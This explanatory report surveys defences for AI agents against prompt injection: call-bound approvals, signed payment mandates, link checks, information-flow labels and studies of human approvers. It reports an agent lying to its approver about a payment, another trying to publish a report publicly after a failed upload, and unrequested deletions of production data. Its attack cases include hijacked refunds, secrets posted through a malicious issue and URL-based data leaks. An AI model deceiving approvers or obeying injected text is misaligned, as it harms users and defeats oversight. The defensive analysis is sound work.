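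Suppose someone changes the amount to $1,800 after the employee has approved $180. The executor's hash no longer matches the one the phone signed, so the refund doesn't run. The agent can't get around this by sending the gate new arguments with the old request number, because ASU runs only the stored call and returns an error if the new arguments differ. In scripted tests, changing the arguments after approval always worked when the approval covered only the session, and never worked against ASU.

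If the agent presents the $180 approval a second time, the hash matches but the gate has already marked the approval as used. If the gate waited for a successful reply before marking it, a lost reply could lead to two payments. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks tool calls against formally verified rules, records a reservation before the tool runs, so that nobody can repeat a single-use action while its outcome is unknown. In *Agenra* (2026), an approval for one exact call is used up even if the tool fails. With that rule, if the payment service times out, an employee has to find out whether the money went through and may have to approve the refund again.

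Finally, suppose the employee doesn't recognise the account number. None of the technical checks will help, because the thief's account was in the tool call from the beginning and every hash will match. The employee has to refuse the refund or phone the customer, using the number in the shop's records, not one from the ticket. The line saying that the account is new is the most useful part of the design at this point. If the request expires during the phone call, the gate has to issue a new one.

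### Precedents in banking and authentication

Banks faced a similar problem with codes for online payments. If a code proves only that the customer is present, a thief who intercepts it can use it to authorise a different payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) therefore requires dynamic linking for remote electronic payments. The payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both, so changing either one invalidates it. The provider may accept each code only once. If the payer approves a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and to the named payees.

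The provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. Otherwise, a thief could leave the code correctly linked to a fraudulent payment and change only what the payer reads.

An agent's gate extends dynamic linking to every argument. For a payment, the amount and the payee cover most of what can go wrong, but an email can do harm through its text or an extra recipient. Kodathala and colleagues used a simulated approver with assumed error rates to compare a full card with one that showed only the payee and amount. On AgentDojo, 20% of attacks got past the approver with the shorter card and 6% with the full one.

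The requirement for a separate channel comes from rules about logging in. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device that the person controls and that the verifying system can contact over an independent channel. The channel may end on the same device as the login, provided the device doesn't leak information between the two without the person's participation. The EU regulation similarly allows a phone to serve several purposes, but the provider must use separate secure environments inside it.

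An approval window on the employee's own computer could meet NIST's condition if the agent has no access to that computer. It would fail if the agent could read the screen and click the button.

NIST also requires the person to complete the process within 10 minutes and allows each secret to be used only once. It forbids email for this purpose because an attacker may need only a password to read the mailbox, or may intercept the message in transit. A shop that uses a support agent has another reason to avoid email, because the agent's job may include reading the mailbox.

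NIST no longer accepts a method in which the person compares two codes and taps "approve", because people tended to approve without comparing them. The person must now carry the code from one channel to the other, for instance by typing a code from their phone into the login page. This change needs care when applied to agents, because a hijacked agent can read a code that an employee types into its chat. Unless the code is tied to one refund, the agent can use it to approve a different one. In Kodathala and colleagues' scripted tests of substitution, this happened every time with ordinary one-time codes.

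NIST's rules establish who is taking part, while dynamic linking establishes which payment they agreed to. An agent's approval needs both.

### Backchannel authentication

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) specifies a standard way to ask for approval on a separate device. The protocol, CIBA, was designed for cases such as a call centre authenticating a caller. The requesting software, called the client, contacts an identity provider and names the user. The provider returns a request number with an expiry time and asks the user for a decision on their phone. If the user agrees, the client exchanges the request number, which works only once, for an access token.

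The client can include a short "binding message" that appears on both devices, so the user can tell that they belong to the same request. The specification suggests something like a random code, which links the devices but doesn't show the user the $180 or the account. Developers can attach structured details with an extension called Rich Authorization Requests. Kodathala and colleagues point out that even then, the details come from the requesting system, anyone who holds the resulting token can use it, and the token doesn't carry the user's signature on the details.

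The shop's gate should therefore act as the CIBA client. If the agent were the client, a hijacked agent could write the binding message and receive the token. The gate also has to compare the approved refund with the one it is about to pay, because basic CIBA doesn't do this.

The CIBA specification has been final since September 2021, and companies are now using it for agents. MuleSoft, for example, has added CIBA to its agent gateway for approving high-risk operations. *CIBA Push Device Binding* (Bandyopadhayaya, 2026) proposes a way for CIBA to contact phones that have been registered and verified in a separate process. It is an Internet-Draft from July 2026 and not yet a standard.

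### URL mode in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol has a feature called elicitation that lets a tool's server ask the user for information. In form mode, the question and the answer pass through the application that runs the agent. Kodathala and colleagues showed that a form can establish little about the action a user is approving. They had a server use the same message to request approval for two payments, one of 10 to one account and one of 10,000 to another. The application received identical requests, and both payments ran after the user accepted.

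URL mode sends the user to a web page. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires it for passwords, payment credentials and other secrets that must not pass through the application. The application has to show the full address, get the user's consent before opening the page, and open it in a way that prevents the application and the model from reading it. The user's input goes directly to the server.

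The reply "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the link. A developer who treated it as approval of the refund would issue the refund before the employee had read the page. The server must check its own records to see whether the user finished. It must also verify that the person who opens the page is the one who started the request, since an attacker could otherwise send the link to someone else and get them to complete it.

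URL mode first appeared in the November 2025 version of the protocol and remains in the July 2026 version, with a warning that its design may change. According to Model Context Protocol, the July version no longer notifies the application when the user has finished. The application instead repeats its original request to learn the outcome, so code written for the November version may need updating.

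The protocol provides the separate channel but leaves the contents of the page to the server. To use it for refunds, the shop would have to write the description from the stored call and tie the employee's answer to that call's hash.

### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) specifies more of this itself. It is meant for shopping agents, so it would need changes to cover the support agent's refunds. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two signed records called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for it. The merchant signs the basket first, and both mandates contain a hash of that signed basket. If the agent changes an item or a price afterwards, the hash no longer matches.

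The user approves the purchase on a Trusted Surface, an interface that must run on deterministic code without a language model. The shopping agent can assemble a mandate but can't supply the user's signature.

AP2 also lets an agent buy things while the user is away, under an "open" mandate that the user signs in advance. According to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, this mandate captures the user's goals and limits, such as a budget, before there is a specific basket. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for the final purchase, and the merchant and payment companies check it against the limits. A hijacked agent can still choose any purchase within those limits. If the user allowed up to $100 for running shoes from any shop, an injected instruction could determine which shoes the agent buys and from which shop.

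AP2's reference software rejected every attempt by Kodathala and colleagues to change a signed payment, but they found weaknesses around the signatures. The sample approval card displayed the payee's name while the signature covered the payee's ID, so two different payees could look the same on the card. Several small purchases could also add up to more than the budget unless the developer kept a running total.

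Google announced AP2 in September 2025, according to AP2's website, and the specification is at version 0.2. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026. The alliance is using it and a related Mastercard framework as an initial foundation for its own specifications. Developers can already build on AP2, but the industry standard based on it is still in development.

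| Mechanism | Status | What the developer still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| CIBA | Final since 2021 | A full description of the action, and a check that the approved action is the one that runs |
| URL mode | In the July 2026 protocol, may change | The approval page, and a link between the answer and the exact call |
| AP2 | Version 0.2, with FIDO standards in development | A clear display, and a running total for purchases made while the user is away |

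### When the approved action differs from the one that runs

Kumar (*Loopjacking*, 2026) found mismatches between approved and executed actions in released agent products, and blocked them by displaying the complete action and comparing it again at the moment of use. Mismatches can also arise without an attacker. Wang (*Approval Laundering*, 2026) studied them in Claude Code using harmless tasks with no injected instructions.

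In one of Wang's tests, the user had approved an exact command to save a set of changes to a project's history. A script in the project ran automatically before each save and added all the other changed files. The agent issued the approved command unchanged, but in 9 of 20 runs the save included a private notes file that the user hadn't meant to save. Wang set up the project to make this possible, so the rate is not an estimate of how often it happens in ordinary work.

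Wang then built an approval token that covered the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. It stopped one agent from using another's approval and prevented an approval from carrying over into a different session. It made almost no difference to the notes file, because the executed command was identical to the approved one. The added files came from a script that the command triggered.

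A hash of the arguments protects a refund better than it protects a shell command, because the refund goes to a payment service that does one predictable thing with an amount and an account. A shell command can have different effects depending on the files around it, so the operator also needs a sandbox.

The world can also change between the approval and the action. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes this as a gap between the time of check and the time of use. On the web, the gap can last several seconds while the model works out its next step, and waiting for a person to confirm makes it longer. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) notes that the page can still change during the gap, and that the browser gives the agent no way to check the page and act on it in a single step.

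Suppose a colleague refunds order 7731 by hand while the employee is on the phone to the customer. The agent's refund still has the approved amount and account, so its hash matches and the shop pays twice. *LEANGUARD* prevents this by tying each confirmation to a revision number for the records the decision was based on. The manual refund would change the revision number, so the gate would reject the old approval.

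| Mismatch | Design rule |
|---|---|
| The description leaves out part of the action | Code writes the description from the complete call |
| Two different actions look the same | Show every value in full and make hidden characters visible |
| The arguments change after approval | Run the stored call and recompute its hash first |
| An approval works twice | Mark its single-use number as used before acting |
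| An approval carries over to another agent or session | Include the user, agent and session in the hash |
| A standing approval grows to cover other recipients | Fix every argument except those the user explicitly left open, and limit those |
| The command sets off something the user didn't approve | Limit its effects with a sandbox |
| The records change while the user decides | Include their revision number and check it again before acting |

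### What a signature proves

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program that analyses security protocols, to prove several properties of ASU. Each approval can lead to at most one execution. Any action that runs under an approval must match a hash that the user's phone signed, provided an attacker couldn't register their own phone first. Anyone with the user's public key can check the signature later without trusting the shop.

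Kodathala and colleagues needed two more assumptions to prove that the user approved the action, and not merely that the phone signed it. First, the page on the phone must show the same action that the phone is signing, because a phone's signing system doesn't display the contents of the hash. Second, the user must decide from the description written by code, not from the agent's explanation. Without the second assumption, Tamarin found an attack in which the agent claims to be sending 5 to Alice while the call pays 500 to an attacker. The user approves, and the phone produces a valid signature for the payment of 500.

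They also measured how much this assumption matters, using AgentDojo attacks in which the agent lied about its action. When a simulated approver compared the displayed action with the user's task, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with the agent's description and 3% with ASU's card. When the approver believed the agent's explanation wherever it appeared, attacks succeeded 54% of the time with either, because ASU's card also includes the explanation, labelled as untrusted. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%.

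The agent's explanation hardly affected the language models acting as approvers once they had the card. Kodathala and colleagues didn't test people, so these results don't show how often an employee would be misled. Until someone tests that, the safer choice for the shop is to leave the agent's explanation off the approval screen.

The difference between signing a purchase and understanding it could also matter in a dispute. AP2's specification describes its verified mandates and receipts as evidence of what the user saw. A valid signature is strong evidence that the user's key signed a particular purchase, but to show what the user saw, the company would also need evidence that the Trusted Surface displayed that purchase correctly, such as a record of the exact screen and the software version that produced it. Even that record would not show whether the employee had phoned the customer about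 the new account or simply believed the thief's ticket.

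## How can private data be stopped from leaving?

The shop's gate can stop a refund more easily than a leak of private data, because the data can leave in a tool call that appears only to read information.

Suppose the support agent can open web pages to check a delivery company's notices about delays. To open a page, it sends the page's address to the company's server, including any text at the end such as `?order=7731`. If an injected instruction gets the agent to open a page on an attacker's site with a customer's name at the end of the address, the attacker can read the name in the server's log. The agent has sent no message, and the employee may see nothing unusual. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that the request can happen in the background, when an application loads an image or previews a link.

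A gate that stops only calls that send or change something would let through a request to read a web page, even if the address contained private data. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for controlling what agents do on the command line. It counts every web request as sending data, because the server can store whatever the address contains and nobody can take a request back once it has arrived.

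Willison (2026) describes two leaks of this kind in released products. An attack on Claude's page-fetching tool extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval. Data could leak even though the user was the only recipient, because displaying such an email could load an image from an attacker's server, and the request for that image could contain the data.

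### The Rule of Two

These attacks need the whole lethal trifecta in one session: untrusted content, private data and an outward channel. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
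- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check. Property C is broader than the trifecta's outward channel, so it also covers actions that leak no data, such as issuing a refund.

The shop could remove any one property. Without A, the support agent couldn't read tickets. Without B, it could answer only general questions. C is the best one to give up, because the agent could still save drafts for an employee to send. It would also have to stop opening web addresses that it writes itself, because those can carry data out too. Meta applies the same restriction to a travel assistant in one of its examples.

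An agent can also switch between pairs during a session. It might research a subject on the open web, then lose its network connection before it opens internal records. Starting a new session clears the agent's context, but it doesn't remove an injected instruction that the agent has saved to its long-term memory. McKerchar warns in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, that a poisoned memory entry loads in every later session.

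Many useful agents need all three properties, as McKerchar acknowledges, so the rule often shows only that an operator needs a further check. An agent that holds secrets and has internet access can leak them even from inside a sandbox. A strict list of permitted destinations would help, but someone has to update it for every new service, and an agent that researches the open web can't work within a short list.

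### OpenAI's link check

ChatGPT has to open pages all over the web, so OpenAI checks individual addresses instead of sites. This check is part of Safe Url, the mechanism that looks for conversation data on its way to a third party. It works as follows:

1. A crawler, software that visits public pages and records their addresses, builds an index. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
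2. When the agent is about to open an address, the software looks for exactly the same address in the index.
3. If it finds a match, the page loads automatically.
4. If it doesn't, the software either tells the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. The warning displays the address and explains that it may contain information from the conversation.

An address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain a particular user's data. The delivery company's public page about a strike would load without a warning. The same address with a customer's postcode added would not match. Neither would a genuine tracking page for one customer's parcel, because the crawler could not have found it. The check can't distinguish the two, so some useful pages will trigger a warning. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*,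 a security researcher's blog post, ChatGPT also treats an address as safe if the user typed it into the chat. An employee could therefore paste in the tracking link.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and found two weaknesses. Many legitimate sites have redirects, links that forward the visitor elsewhere. If the software checks only the first site, an attacker can use a redirect to send the request to their own server. A strict list would also produce many false alarms, which could train people to click through warnings without reading them.

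OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. The page may still contain lies or injected instructions, and data can still leave in an email or a form. An agent can also still leak a small amount of information through its choice of which public pages to open. Embrace The Red suggests making this harder by storing copies of pages or not letting the agent open the same address twice in a session.

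The check also protects only the products that use it. OpenAI introduced an early version in December 2023, but the researcher behind Embrace The Red later found that the company's macOS and iOS apps lacked it. By March 2026, OpenAI was using Safe Url for navigation in its Atlas browser and for searches in Deep Research, among other places.

### Chrome's origin sets

A browser agent logged in to the user's accounts can also send data by typing it into a form on a public page, which a check on addresses wouldn't catch. Browsers have a same-origin policy that limits how code from one origin (roughly, one site) can interact with another, but an agent can get around this by reading on one site and typing on another.

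Parker describes Agent Origin Sets, a restriction on Chrome's agent. For each task, the browser keeps one set of sites that the agent can read and another that it can both read and act on.

Suppose a user wants the ingredients for a recipe added to a supermarket basket. The agent can read the recipe site and write to the supermarket site. A comment under the recipe tells the agent to copy the user's email into a public forum. The agent can't open the mailbox or post in the forum, because neither site is in its readable or writable set. If the recipe page contains an advert from an unrelated site, Chrome doesn't show the advert to the model.

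A gating function decides which sites are relevant to the task. Like the User Alignment Critic, it receives no web content, so the comment can't make it add the forum. Before the agent visits a new site, whether on its own or because a page sends it there, a variant of the Critic checks whether the site is relevant. Chrome also has a fixed rule that limits the addresses the model writes to known public ones, much like OpenAI's link check.

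Chrome's first version tracked only the writable set, so it had no separate set of sites that the agent could read but not act on. Parker explains that the team needed to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them.

Even the full design treats each site as a unit, although one site can hold both private and public information. The supermarket's site might show the user's home address on an account page and let anyone post product reviews. An attacker could post a review with an instruction for the agent to copy the address into another review, and the data would never leave the permitted site.

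In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that boundaries between sites are not enough to protect users. They add that blocking all transfers between sites would prevent ordinary tasks, such as collecting laptop specifications from several shops in a note-taking app. Chrome's sets allow such transfers when the task needs them, but they don't solve the problem within a single site.

Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites to compare defences. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything a model writes once it has read untrusted text. SOPGuard, which asks for approval when data crosses between sites, let through 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks, depending on the model. The test didn't include Chrome, whose other checks might have caught some of those attacks.

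SPIDES, their own defence, let none through and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks. It works with parts of a page instead of whole sites, but it relies on website owners to mark which parts are private and which were written by strangers. If the user has listed a site as trusted, SPIDES also trusts any unmarked review on it.

### Labels that follow the data

SPIDES is a form of information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and passes them on to anything made from that data. In *FIDES*, an earlier system from Microsoft, each piece of data has an integrity label, which records whether a stranger could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which limits who may receive it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give rules for combining them. If the agent makes z from x and y, then

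integrity(z) = trusted only if x and y are both trusted

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

The second rule means that only people entitled to read both x and y may read z. A tool can then send z to a group of recipients R only if

R ⊆ readers(z),

that is, if every recipient is one of the permitted readers.

Suppose the shop's staff and Ana may read Ana's order record, and the staff and Ben may read Ben's. The agent can send Ana a reply based on her own record. If it combines the two records, only the staff may read the result, so the agent can't send it to Ana, Ben or an outsider. The customer list therefore stays inside the shop, whatever instructions the ticket contains.

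A language model can mix anything in its context into its next output, and software can't reliably trace which parts the model used. The simplest design therefore applies the restrictions on everything the model has read to the whole session. If the agent handled Ben's ticket and then Ana's in one session, the gate would block the reply to Ana even if it contained nothing about Ben. The shop would need a new session for each ticket.

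### A malicious issue, step by step

In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its software kit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports for a public software project. The agent can read the reports, read and edit files, and post public comments.

Suppose an attacker submits an ordinary-looking report of a build failure that ends with an instruction for the agent to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a reply. The instruction falsely claims a maintainer's permission, and the model treats this claim as true.

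| What the agent does | Label on what it reads | Label on the session afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Runs |
| Reads the secrets file | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Runs |
| Tries to post the secrets as a comment | None | Untrusted, private | Refused, or held for approval |

The comment tool accepts only public data, and the session became private when the agent read the file. Code compares these two labels and blocks the call, so the defence doesn't depend on a model recognising the attack. The developer can have the user decide instead, through an approval request that shows the tool and the label that caused the block. If the attacker had told the agent to change a file, another rule would have blocked the edit, because the editing tool doesn't accept a session that contains untrusted text.

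The example also shows how a broad label causes false alarms. The agent has a file-reading tool so that it can quote source code in its replies, but the tool labels every file private. After the agent reads a harmless source file, the gate will hold its next comment too. The developer could avoid this by labelling the secrets file private and the published code public.

A missing label is more dangerous, because FIDES treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the developer forgot to label the file-reading tool, the gate would let the secrets through. Microsoft is considering a stricter default.

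By default, the software also hides untrusted text from the main model and replaces it with a reference. A second model with no tools can summarise the hidden text, and its summary is labelled untrusted. The main model never reads the attacker's instruction, but it has to work from a summary of the bug report.

The guarantee covers data that the agent passes on directly. Costa and colleagues note that someone who can see which tools the agent calls might still infer private information from its choices. For example, if the agent posts a harmless comment only when a private file contains a certain word, the comment reveals that the word is there. Preventing this would require blocking almost every public action after the agent has read anything private, which they consider too restrictive.

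### What labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks without a defence, after removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged, and none when FIDES enforced its rules. With FIDES, the agent completed a smaller share of ordinary tasks in all four workplaces.

| Workplace | No defence | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75.0% | 59.0% |
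| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% |

Some of these failures happened because the rules worked as intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but FIDES doesn't allow an untrusted file to determine where money goes. Other failures happened because GPT-4o handled the hidden text badly. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

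The comparison is also somewhat unfair to FIDES because it treats every blocked call as final. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that an agent without labels usually asks for approval before every consequential action. They therefore counted how many approvals each design needed across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. With o3-mini, an agent that asked every time needed 48.2 approvals on average. Basic labels reduced this to 32.4 and FIDES to 18.8, and the number of tasks completed was similar.

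Kolluri and colleagues reduced the number further by telling the agent about the labels and letting it ask the user to endorse a text, which makes the text trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves time, but if someone has added an invented bill for garden repairs to the email, a user who misses that line will authorise the payment without seeing another confirmation prompt.

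FLOWSH, released in November 2026, tracks which files and sites a shell command reads as it runs, because the command's text doesn't reveal all its effects. It holds changes to files until it has checked them, and checks each web request before sending it. In the tests, a request could go out if the destination was allowed to read the data. It could also go out if everything read so far was trusted, since no injected instruction could then have caused it.

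Kim and colleagues ran 17 office-style tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol. They compared FLOWSH with an agent whose only restrictions were approval requests. The simulated approver never made a mistake.

| | No restrictions | FLOWSH |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed with an approver | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Tasks completed with no approver | 94.1% | 58.8% |
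| Attacks that succeeded with no approver | 100% | 0% |

The 100% comes from a worst-case test in which the attacker fully controls the model as soon as it reads the injected text. GPT-6.2 Sol would resist many of these attacks, but the zero for FLOWSH doesn't depend on the model's resistance.

Nearly all of FLOWSH's lost work came from tasks that needed both untrusted and private data. With no approver, it completed only 6 of 27 runs of these tasks, but all 24 runs of the others. When it could ask for approval, it completed 21 of the 27, with about 2.5 approvals for each. The Rule of Two requires supervision for these tasks once the agent also has an outward channel, so the labels lead FLOWSH to ask for approval mostly where supervision is needed.

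On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, approvals fell from 9.7 to 0.4 per completed task, while the share of tasks completed fell from 77.5% to 67.8%. Some of that loss came from a limitation unrelated to labels. FLOWSH shuts down every program when the command that started it ends, so it can't run tasks that need a background server.

### Where a code upload will land

Claude Code's auto mode doesn't label data, and a command that uploads a code repository doesn't list the repository's contents. The upload's destination is one of the few firm facts available to the classifier.

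Anthropic explains that the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. A team's code belongs in its own private repository but not in a public one. Auto mode therefore checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, both when the agent uploads code changes and when it proposes them to another project. The classifier also has rules about where secrets and other confidential information may go.

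The trusted category matters because an attacker can also own a private repository. Uploading the shop's code there would hide it from the public but not from the attacker.

Data can also leak without an attacker. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. OpenAI's link check looks only at addresses that the agent opens, so it isn't designed to stop an agent from publishing a document on a well-known site.

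### Comparing the four

| | What it guarantees | What it needs in advance | How often it interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's link check | An address that loads automatically was already public | An index of public addresses | When the agent needs an address outside the index; no published rate |
| Chrome's origin sets | The agent acts only on sites approved for the task | A correct judgement of which sites are relevant | No published rate; the gating function decides without asking the user |
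| FIDES and similar labels | Labelled data doesn't go directly to anyone outside its permitted readers | Correct labels on data and rules for each tool | 1.2 approvals per office task and 0.4 per command-line task in FLOWSH's tests |
| Auto mode's destination check | The classifier receives the destination's status, but its verdict can be wrong | Which repositories are public, private or trusted | No separate rate; in an earlier test, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless calls |

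The link check is the easiest to add to an existing product because it needs no information about the user's task or data, but it has the narrowest guarantee. Labels protect against leaks through emails, comments and uploads as well as web addresses. However, someone has to label every source correctly, and an agent that reads both strangers' text and private data will often have to stop and ask for confirmation.

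Chrome's sets and auto mode need less preparation, but each depends on a model's judgement. Chrome's code will enforce the wrong boundary if the gating function wrongly adds a site, and auto mode will run an upload that its classifier wrongly approves.

Labels suit the support agent because the shop's database already records which customer each order belongs to. The gate could let a reply about Ana's order go to the email address in Ana's record without asking anyone, and hold the reply if the ticket gives a different address. The shop would still need a link check or a short list of delivery companies' pages, because the agent reads a stranger's text and a customer's record before it opens any page.

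## Do people catch the dangerous requests they are asked to approve?

The simulated approver in FLOWSH's tests never made a mistake, but real people do approve harmful requests. A gate that holds a call for confirmation therefore stops a harmful call only if the person asked rejects it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic published a controlled study of this question in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, in which they approved or refused an agent's commands in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer without ever running the command. Anthropic compared the answers with the verdicts of auto mode, Claude Code's classifier, on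 the same commands.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. If a tester had reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the combined rate would have been 89.6%, or 943 commands. The testers were a poor backup for auto mode because they blocked only 5% of the dangerous commands it allowed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

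Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people have to approve many mostly harmless actions. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been approving them quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't fully explain the misses, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on.

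The environment was artificial and the testers had no code of their own to lose, so any tester who assumed the command couldn't hurt anyone was right. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests, and 82.2% of the 107 who answered said they were more likely to grant one in a controlled or isolated environment. People guarding their own work would probably do better than 13.6%, but the testers' results can't show by how much.

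Anthropic also had a product to justify, as it published the results when announcing that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans. The announcement doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in these sessions, and a comparison limited to dangerous commands favours whichever side blocks more. Auto mode probably didn't do better just by blocking more of everything, since an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of harmless calls. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is also too wide for any of these objections to explain easily.

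Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

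When people catch fewer dangerous requests, fewer questions are worth asking. In the earlier refund example, asking paid for itself above $500 if employees caught half of the fraudulent refunds. If they caught 13.6%, the threshold would rise to about $1,840, and at 5% it would be $5,000. The formula also leaves out that each question may reduce the attention the employee gives to the next one.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

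Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier in 2026. Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, which may be true, but the approval rate alone can't show it.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which two are dangerous and the rest are what the user wants. A perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of them, and someone who never reads a prompt approves 100%. Their approval rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points, even though the first reviewer blocks both dangerous requests and the second blocks neither. A 97% rate is lower than either, so users must refuse some harmless requests too, perhaps because they would have done the job another way. Measuring whether people catch dangerous requests requires planting some and counting how many they refuse, as Anthropic did.

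People give mixed accounts of how carefully they check requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Approving file reads at a glance and saving attention for deletions is a sensible strategy, even though it leads to a high approval rate. But it depends on recognising which requests deserve attention.

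Users' settings are better evidence that people want to avoid the permission prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed, which removes the user's chance to catch a dangerous request at the prompt.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they evidently read them. Plans are written in ordinary language, and users know better than anyone what they want done. But users usually reject a plan because they want something different, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

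### A game with many threats

Some people do much better than Anthropic's testers. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) describes a browser game in which the player approves or denies a coding agent's commands against the clock. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two thirds of the threats.

Some of that success came from blocking too many safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Another 7% approved everything.

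Players were best at spotting commands that looked destructive.

| Kind of threat | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Obvious destruction, such as deleting the whole disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes, such as a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33.4% |
| Reading files outside the task, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |

Players also blocked 45% of requests to run a routine command that clears out old build files, probably because it begins with the same letters as a command that wipes a disk. The threat they missed most often, 64.7% of the time, was a request to run a project script with a harmless-sounding name. The script sent data to an outside server, and the agent's log showed the script's contents just above the prompt. Players seem to have judged many commands by their appearance, which is unreliable because a script with a familiar name can contain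 any code.

The catch rates in the game and Anthropic's study aren't directly comparable, because the two used different commands, people and instructions. But the rarity of threats probably explains much of the difference. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew to look for them. A player who read closely would find one every few seconds. Anthropic's testers had no warning and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Injected instructions are rarer still in real work, where a programmer may read and approve hundreds of commands without finding a harmful one.

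The players were timed and still caught more, so time pressure doesn't explain the contrast, though it may explain some of the misses within the game. Miss rates fell over the first few commands and then rose towards the end of a run, when players were hurrying to fit in more answers. Runs averaged only about ten decisions, so the game can't show what happens after 50.

### Does expertise help?

Technical expertise may not help people notice that an attacker has compromised their agent, even though it should help them read a shell command. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do ordinary tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or replying to email, with compromised agents, then asked whether anything had seemed unusual. With only a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% had noticed something. The rate was 6.8% among people with technical expertise and 9.6% among the others.

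Li and colleagues call this an expert's paradox and suggest that specialists check the quality of the work but trust the process behind it. The difference, roughly 5 of 69 people against 11 of 114, is too small to show that experts do worse, but it does suggest that expertise gives no large advantage. Participants were judging an agent's finished work, not approving tool calls, so the rates are weak evidence of how often they would have approved a dangerous command.

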